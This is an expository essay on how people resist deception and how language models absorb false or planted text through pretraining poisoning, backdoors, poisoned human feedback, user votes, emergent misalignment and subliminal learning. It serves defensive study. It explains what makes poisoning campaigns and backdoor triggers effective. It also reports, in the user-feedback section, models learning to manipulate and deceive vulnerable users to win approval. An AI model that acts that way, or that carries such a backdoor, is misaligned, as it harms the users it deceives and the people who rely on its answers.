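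According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. This can be sensible where lies are rare, and Mascaro and Morin cite surveys in which American adults reported telling fewer than two lies a day. Someone who is poor at detecting lies might doubt 60% of lies but also 40% of true statements. If 2% of the statements they heard were lies, about 97% of the statements they doubted would be true. They would misjudge about 40% of all statements, compared with 2% if they had believed everything. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an adversary would pick the lies that do the most harm.

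Sperber and colleagues object that a listener who isn't already vigilant couldn't notice when to be suspicious. This considerably narrows the disagreement, because both sides accept that people usually believe what they hear, and both must assume a background process that can interrupt that belief.

Hugo Mercier, a co-author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, takes the argument further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are hard to influence, that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that we lose more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Part of his disagreement with Gilbert and Levine disappears if we separate two quantities that Kubsch borrows from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well someone tells true from false, and the criterion is how much suspicion it takes before they reject a claim. Gilbert and Levine mainly make claims about the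 criterion. A trusting person can still have good sensitivity, and being suspicious of everything doesn't guarantee that someone can tell which claims are false.

### Lies, headlines, advice and phishing

People are very poor at detecting lies when they have only a speaker's behaviour to go on. A 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, the standard evidence on this, found that they do little better than guessing. Other studies that Sperber and colleagues cite found that training doesn't make people good at it, and that adults struggle even when the liars are three years old. This is because no simple sign, such as a blush or shifting eyes, reliably reveals a liar. Machines haven't solved the problem either. Mascaro and Morin recount that William Marston, whose research inspired the polygraph, claimed nearly 100% accuracy for his test, which later proved quite unreliable.

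People do much better with news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On a common scale from 0 to 1, false items averaged about 0.36 and true ones about 0.60 before weighting. In the full analysis, the gap was 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news on average.

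The participants were also somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations, and 59% of individuals showed this bias towards doubt. Political disagreement made them more suspicious of news from the other side, true or false, but did not significantly affect how well they told the two apart. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* reports on a meta-analysis of 31 US studies in which older adults and people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false, while education made no significant difference.

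These results support Mercier, but they probably overstate how well people do. Asking people to rate accuracy makes them think about it, which they may not do while browsing. Fact-checking websites had also already singled out most of the false items. Three papers, with 10,170 participants in total, instead used fresh headlines collected automatically from news outlets. Their participants were worse at telling true news from false and erred towards belief. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that the sceptical bias probably depends on how researchers choose the false news. On the evidence so far, people can recognise the typical debunked story, but it is much less clear how well they would recognise stories designed to escape detection.

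Taking advice requires a different skill, which is deciding how far to move. In Ilan Yaniv's experiments, people gave an estimate, saw somebody else's and could revise their own. They generally moved towards the other estimate, but by less than it deserved. When the two estimates are equally good and independent, moving too little loses some accuracy, but not much. Moving a fraction $w$ of the way multiplies the expected squared error by $(1-w)^2+w^2$, which is 0.5 for an even average and 0.58 for somebody who moves only 30% of the way. The smaller move therefore still gets 84% of the benefit. It also limits the harm if the adviser is lying, since advice that is 100 units off shifts the estimate by 30 units instead of 50. Some discounting is therefore worthwhile, provided that bad advisers are common enough.

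Phishing, in which an attacker sends an email disguised as a legitimate one, is the closest parallel to the forged clinic letter. In a 2025 study at UC San Diego Health, employees received simulated phishing emails over several months, and those who had been trained did almost the same as those who hadn't. Even a workforce that rarely falls for phishing would be exposed, because an attacker who emails hundreds of employees needs to fool only one.

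### Norms, procedures and the drive-through window

Some individuals will always fail, so much of human resistance has to come from the arrangements around them. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe these arrangements in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that contrasts people with language models. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. No worker would comply, and the essay credits this to three layers of defence.

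In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan describe layers of human defense, starting with instinct. People have a rough sense of what is normal and are especially careful about actions that are costly or impossible to reverse. The next layer is social. People follow norms and remember who has cooperated or cheated, and emotions such as gratitude and anger lead them to reward or punish those people. The outermost layer is institutional and includes training, approvals and rules about when to call a manager. Schneier and Raghavan also describe an "interruption reflex", in which people stop what they were doing automatically and think again when something feels off. They argue from everyday experience and give no measurements, but the reflex closely resembles the background monitoring that Sperber and colleagues propose.

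These defences failed at fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, when a man phoned claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search employees and carry out other bizarre acts. Schneier and Raghavan observe that successful scams are often slow, because the scammer needs time to change what the victim regards as normal. They also note that people sometimes obey a superior even when they believe the order breaks the rules. Claiming to be the police exploits this tendency. The caller also seems to have chosen his target well, because a worker with doubts would normally take them to the manager, whom he had already deceived.

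Institutions can check both content and the people it comes from. Sperber and colleagues mention courts, where each side attacks the other's evidence, and science, where reviewers look for faults in a paper before a journal publishes it. Professional qualifications save pharmacists from testing every doctor's knowledge. All of these checks can fail. Reviewers favour famous authors, and some institutions protect a dogma instead of testing it.

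Crowds without such organisation have a mixed record. Pfänder and Altay cite studies in which small groups of ordinary people judged news as well as professional fact-checkers. But rumours become less accurate as they spread through crowds. If each person passes a story on correctly 95% of the time, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten retellings intact. Sperber and colleagues describe individual vigilance as short-sighted. Face to face, people may notice that two witnesses got their story from the same place, but they rarely notice when everyone around them got a shared belief from the same place.

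### What people learn from being fooled

People can check whether a claim fits what they already know, form a quick impression of the speaker, and remember who was right before. These individual defences work best for someone who knows the subject and has met the source repeatedly. Protection against a competent liar on an unfamiliar subject is mostly collective, because the individual can't spot contradictions or tell from the liar's behaviour that they are lying.

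Learning after a deception does not follow this division. Four-year-olds decided which woman to believe after hearing only four objects named, but their lesson was unusually easy because they already knew what a brush was and saw the mistake at once. A patient who takes a weekly drug every day may fall ill without connecting the illness to a web page. Even with feedback, people don't always learn, as the three-year-olds with the sticker and the trained hospital employees show. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds stopped trusting voice assistants and robots that had been wrong but kept trusting humans who had been wrong.

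A group can learn from one member's misfortune if the victim reports it and somebody passes on the warning or changes a procedure. A pharmacy that has accepted one forged letter can require a call to the clinic for every unusual dose, which protects staff who never saw the forgery. Such lessons don't spread by themselves, and the telephone scam still worked on new restaurants after it had worked on others.

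Exposure also does lasting harm to a liar who has a reputation to protect. Sperber and colleagues think this is partly why most communication is honest. It also helps make Levine's default of believing others safe in ordinary life. An attacker who can write under a new name each time avoids most of this harm.

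## False and planted text in pretraining data

Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly written by strangers, and the training procedure treats true sentences, honest mistakes and planted lies the same way. It has no equivalent of a person remembering who misled them and being more careful with that person next time.

### What a model learns from a false sentence

During pretraining, the model takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a page begins "Patients take this drug once" and the model gives "daily" a probability of $p$. If the page continues with "daily", the model's loss, or penalty, is $-\log p$, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The push on the model's score for "daily" is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strong when $p is low and weak when $p$ is high. The calculation doesn't take into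 account whether the sentence is true or who wrote it.

One page rarely determines what a model learns, because other pages contradict it. If 900 out of 1,000 otherwise identical passages about the drug say "weekly" and 100 say "daily", the model minimizes its average loss by giving "daily" a probability of 10%. It has then learned how people write about the drug, including how often they get it wrong. The model will give the right schedule if it always outputs the most likely word, but it will give the wrong one about one time in ten if it samples words according to their probabilities. Adding passages that repeat the error raises that rate, and adding passages that contradict it lowers the rate. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models do settle conflicts between claims by how often each one appears.

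Real passages are never identical, so context also matters. If the wrong schedule appears mostly in forum posts and the right one mostly in leaflets, the model predicts best by learning which schedule goes with which kind of source. A patient who writes like a forum user may then be more likely to get the wrong schedule. In a more extreme case, a false claim always appears beside an odd phrase that no accurate page contains. Backdoors are therefore easier to plant than one might expect, because nothing else in the data contradicts the claim where the phrase appears.

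### Whether models learn which sources to prefer

Pretraining keeps no record of sources, but the text itself often reveals them, and a model can learn that some kinds of text are more reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned models on statements linking invented names to real people, and marked each statement with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and the other marked statements that did not. The researchers then trained the models on new statements with both tags, without any questions to confirm them. When the models later answered questions, they relied more on the new statements that had the reliable tag.

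Nobody had told the models what the tags meant. They could learn the difference only because other training data confirmed one tag's statements and not the other's, which is roughly how the four-year-olds learned which woman to believe. A source that is accurate on easily confirmed subjects could presumably become trusted this way and then get a lie accepted.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found a similar effect in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies. Mixing in a lot of junk text greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of the useful text recovered much of the loss, because the model learned which domains were rich in knowledge. Both experiments are from before 2025 and used small models. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model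 Pre-training*. With web addresses attached to the text for most of training, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched ordinary pretraining with a third less data. This shows that source labels help models learn, but the experiment didn't test whether they protect against planted falsehoods.

Slocum and colleagues give some reason to doubt that these would protect much. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an existing chat model, on 40,000 invented documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. When they varied the documents, how consistently and directly the text supported the claim mattered more than how credible its source appeared.

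In the same experiments, a model trained to treat 450°F, rather than 350°F, as the usual temperature for baking cakes also used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models maintained most of the false claims when researchers told them that their recent training had included something false, and also when a second model argued against the claims for four turns. By contrast, they often abandoned claims that researchers had put only in their instructions.

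Plausible false claims were much easier to implant. Training succeeded with false claims about recent events, and even with a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, but was much less successful with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained model used this law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a model's existing knowledge offers some protection, which is weakest on obscure or recent subjects. These results probably overstate the danger from ordinary web text, since half of the training documents supported the false claim.

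### How planted text reaches the training data

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could alter widely used datasets. An attacker could buy lapsed domains on a dataset's list of web addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. An attacker could also make a bad edit to Wikipedia just before one of the periodic snapshots that developers often use. The edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

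Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The compiler of a list can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, so that anyone who downloads the file later can reject it if it has changed, though this also rejects pages that changed for innocent reasons. Wikipedia can leave recent edits out of its snapshots until editors have had time to review them, or copy pages in an unpredictable order. Neither remedy catches text that was already false when the compiler first collected it and that nobody has corrected.

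In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger entry point for planted text, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most open pretraining data, and simulated planting comments on them without posting anything online. They then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

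| Stage | Share passing this stage |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get planted comments onto 250 pages of the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They chose 250 because of the backdoor result by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The comparison favors the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, and the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment were far longer. The estimate also assumes that sites don't block the posts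 with protections that can't be seen in an archived page.

Planted advertisements rarely reach the data because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load. Whether an attack is practical therefore depends on details of how developers collect text.

### The 250-document experiments

Before October 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100,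 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

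The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at every size, once the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether this depended on the particular behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, rather than their share of the data.

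Their explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate training steps include poisoned text. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same step, the attack needed more examples in total. Another possible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding billions of them does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. If this is right, the rule may not hold for a plain false claim such as the wrong drug schedule, because every accurate page about the drug contradicts it.

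The result has other limits. Gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and leading commercial models are larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

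### Tests of harder behaviours in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The trigger in one version was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, while in the other it was an ordinary kind of text that might appear in the user's own request.

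| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the largest model's rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

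It also needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. At a rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues planted around 500,000 documents. With the rare trigger and only 2,500 documents, the smallest number they tried, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts fell to 1.4%. Part of the difference is that their documents were shorter, so all 2,500 came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But an amount of text similar to what had reliably produced gibberish hardly ever produced the harmful command, so 250 documents shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. Each of the smaller tests was also run only once, and a 4-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

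Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size for planted opinions. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, it preferred that choice only 2.6 percentage points more often than the clean model did, and larger models kept proportionally less of the effect than smaller ones. The experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that ordinary conversations give a model a lot of training in neutral comparison but none in ignoring a secret trigger.

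Clean data can also strengthen a poisoning attack rather than dilute it. In fine-tuning experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B, an open model, answer someone called Michael in German. In one run, 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced this behaviour 92% of the time. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone never produced it more than 4% of the time. Adding clean data strengthened the attack up to a point, but too much weakened attacks with few poisoned examples. These results are hard to reconcile with a rule that an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned documents, at least in fine-tuning.

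An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to think in percentages. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If $a$ were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. If it were 2, the damage would fall to a hundredth. In both cases, a few hundred documents among billions of tokens would have almost no effect on general quality, even though they might be enough for a backdoor.

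### Medical misinformation

A false medical claim doesn't need a trigger, but it usually has to compete with accurate text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used open dataset, with medical misinformation written by an AI model, then trained models on the altered data. Clinicians judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

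In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines. Harmful content in the models' output increased by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

The increase is modest compared with the result from Souly and colleagues, who got gibberish almost every time with less than half as many tokens. This difference would fit with accurate text about vaccines counteracting the false text, but the studies measured different things, so comparing them can't confirm that explanation. Even a modest increase could do a lot of harm in a system that answers millions of medical questions.

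Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers, because developers can't easily clean data they have already used. Their program extracts medical claims from an answer, such as a drug and the condition it treats, and flags the answer if any claim is missing from a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its reported F1 score, which combines missed passages and false alarms, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

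The method works regardless of how the falsehood got into the model, so it would also catch honest mistakes. But it depends on the database being complete and up to date. If a manufacturer had just corrected a dose, the program might flag the new dose and accept the old one. The method also suits medicine better than subjects without a comparable database.

### Public campaigns to poison AI

Some people now openly try to poison training data as a protest. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, they hope to feed future models enough bad information to make them less useful. The best-known group is the Reddit forum r/poisonai, which only started in January 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that it has 46,000 followers. Members post absurd claims, such as that bricks grow into houses if you water them,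 and pretend in the comments to believe them.

In June 2026, an AI summary of web pages on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance. Members of r/poisonai had been spreading this story. The evidence suggests that the story reached the summary through search results rather than training, although AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed" it. The summary linked to its supposed sources, and RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* reports that one was a fake local news site and another was a real ABC News story about an Ohio man, which mentioned neither politician. DuckDuckGo said that people had deliberately tricked its search feature and that it was working on a fix.

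DuckDuckGo doesn't train the models it uses. It gets them from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026). One of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. Some other chatbots evidently resisted the story, because members of the group complained in mock outrage that AI models were calling Vance's death satire.

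The posts could still affect future models. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026) notes that Reddit has an agreement allowing OpenAI to train on its content. But making models generally worse would take an enormous amount of text. If all 46,000 followers wrote 10,000 words each, they would produce about 600 million tokens, roughly 0.005% of an 11-trillion-token dataset. Judging by Halder and colleagues' results, this share would do little general damage. A developer could also exclude the forum with a single rule.

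A narrower campaign is more likely to work. The same 600 million tokens would be many times what Alber and colleagues used to shift answers about vaccines, although they would be part of a dataset about a hundred times larger. The campaign would work best with an obscure but plausible claim that few accurate pages contradict, which is nearly the opposite of what r/poisonai does. Political operations such as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites have more suitable material, though evidence that chatbots repeat their claims often comes from systems that search the web.

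### Filtering, deduplication and records of origin

Developers already filter web text heavily, but mostly to remove spam, foreign-language pages and bad writing, so fluent false text can get through. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters did little to single out the planted comments.

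A filter designed to find planted text would do better, but it would have to catch nearly all of it. Suppose a backdoor fails with 100 documents, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The filter then has to remove 60% of the planted documents if the attacker plants 250, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. The attacker can also run any public filter on a document before posting it. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked much better than imitations of chat transcripts, which are easier for a filter to spot. False alarms do little harm, though. Discarding 1% of the clean documents to remove most of the planted ones would usually be worthwhile, unless that 1% contained most of the text in a rare language or on a specialised subject.

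Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, helps with honest errors because a mistaken article copied by a thousand sites may then count only once. It did nothing against the planted comments, since each was on a different page. Comparing individual paragraphs would catch exact copies of a comment, but an attacker can use a language model to word each one differently. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, presumably because a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

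Provenance records let a developer judge text by its origin. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and checking what has changed between two copies of a page. They did not test these measures. Separating comments would probably sacrifice little useful text on a news site, but it would sacrifice a great deal on Reddit, where users write nearly all the text and developers find the informal human writing they want. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University quoted by AdNews, thinks AI companies will accept some poisoning to get that writing.

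If somebody discovers planted text, the developer can also use good records to work out which models were trained on it. Removing its effects is harder and may mean training a new model. For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend assuming that some poisoned data will get through and checking an agent's commands before they run.

To protect against planted comments, the records would have to identify who wrote each passage as well as which site published it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment used domain names, but a comment planted on a respected newspaper's website has the same domain name as the newspaper's own articles. If a model has learned to rely on that domain, the label could make it more likely to believe the comment.

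## Corrupted feedback, fine-tuning data and outside components

Developers know much more about where their post-training data comes from than about who wrote the web pages they train on. They hire the raters, buy examples from named vendors and choose which models to download. There is also far less post-training data, so people could read a good part of it. But some harmful data looks harmless even to a careful reader, and people can't check a downloaded model by reading it as they would text.

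### How ratings become behaviour

The reward model is the one that learns raters' preferences and then scores the assistant's answers during training. Suppose raters compare two answers about the weekly drug, one correct and the other fluent but wrong. For each vote, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}},$$

where $r$ is the score it gives an answer. If a share $q$ of the votes goes to the correct answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer leads the other by $d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

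With 80 votes out of 100, the correct answer leads by 1.39 in log-odds. If 20 hostile raters join and all vote for the wrong answer, the correct one has 80 votes out of 120 and its lead halves to 0.69. It would take more than 60 hostile raters to put the wrong answer ahead. Honest raters can also put it ahead by themselves if its fluency impresses them. If 60 out of 100 prefer it, it leads by 0.41.

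The next step can turn a small lead into near certainty. Developers typically train the assistant to maximise its reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, a reward lead of $d$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{d/\beta}$. If the assistant starts with even odds and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 60–40 split among the raters produces an assistant that gives the wrong schedule 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, but it moves the assistant towards it.

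A secret trigger makes the attack much easier. If the trigger appears only in the hostile raters' questions, no honest votes oppose theirs on those questions, even if they cast only five. Honest votes on ordinary questions then help only to the extent that the reward model treats questions with and without the trigger alike.

### Hostile raters

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated malicious raters by adding a trigger word to some prompts in a public set of human preferences and swapping the raters' choices, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to about 43%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a routine test would have missed the attack.

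The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared reliably only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. A hostile rater can mislabel the answers they are shown but can't score the ones the assistant writes in the next step, so the assistant has to produce some harmful answers by itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce them. Poisoning 3% was enough when the attacker concentrated on a single subject, or when the researchers trained the assistant on the prompts twice. Models with 13 billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 7 billion.

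Rando and Tramèr suspect that controlling 5% of the ratings would be impractical for a real attacker. But a real rater could write prompts designed for the model under attack, whereas they relabelled existing conversations in their simulation. They also assumed that nobody checked the ratings, which made the simulated attack easier. These are old experiments on Llama 2 models, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to current systems.

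### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could use these votes to make the model repeat a false claim to everyone. The user can't write the training answers, but can choose prompts that lead the model to produce the claim some of the time, and upvote it whenever it appears.

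The researchers simulated the votes and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 examples from the attacker and 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a made-up animal | 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
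| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The attack had little effect on the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

The results for free answers are much less alarming, and they are closer to how people use chatbots. When the model wasn't offered the false claim as an option, it reverted to what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary experiment, even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it do so more often. The attack was also far weaker under DPO, another common way of training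 on preferences, with reported rates of 11% when the false claim was offered as an option and 5% for free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but the difference seems too large for that.

Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial chatbot. GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of trials when prompted this way, but the researchers couldn't retrain it on their votes. A developer could also notice an account that casts hundreds of votes for the same claim.

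Users' votes can do harm even when the users aren't hostile. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get it, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. An earlier version of the work, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback*, found that the models singled out the most vulnerable users, so a developer might see nothing wrong in the average conversation. The earlier version also suggests letting outside raters veto users' votes, so that an attacker or a flattered user would at least have to convince someone else.

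### Emergent misalignment

Bad training examples can affect a model's behavior well beyond their subject, so a developer may not be able to judge the risk by reading them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some of these models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

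Other researchers have since reproduced it with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice. A judge then rated 40.7% of the model's answers as misaligned, up from zero. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced this to between 20.8% and 24.2%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes very little of the model.

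Betley and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, so the models must have learned something from the apparent reason for writing it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies from question to question. From the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, which might eventually help developers decide what to test.

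The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research showing that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The model may also give some of the bad answers simply because it has become less capable. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

A competent reviewer could recognise the insecure code or the reckless financial advice, so reading the training data is still useful. Emergent misalignment mainly makes it harder to decide which errors are tolerable. A company that buys data for a finance assistant might accept a few bad investment tips because it assumes the problem will stay within finance, and end up with an assistant that also gives bad medical advice.

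### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from fine-tuning data that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with. A teacher model that has some trait, such as a love of cats, continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted number. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on these sequences. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

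This matters for third-party data because developers often buy examples that another model has written. Harmful traits can transfer too, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in the same way. However, the transfer requires both models to share a base model, so data from an unrelated model should not carry this risk. Most of the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding those positions during training mostly prevents the transfer, but a buyer who has only the finished dataset would struggle to find them.

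Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found more conditions under which subliminal learning fails. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest with additions of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The open model Qwen normally named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Google's Gemma 3 was also susceptible, while Meta's Llama 3.1 was not.

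Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. That conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested, but less so for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results with OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so an artefact of LoRA could still affect many customers.

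Newer research has tried to detect inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing how several datasets from the same teacher change a student. The skills a student learns should differ between a coding dataset and a conversational one, whereas a hidden trait should appear with both. The method assumes that the trait is present in all the datasets and isn't needed for the tasks, and it doesn't suit a buyer with only one dataset. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's known traits isn't enough.

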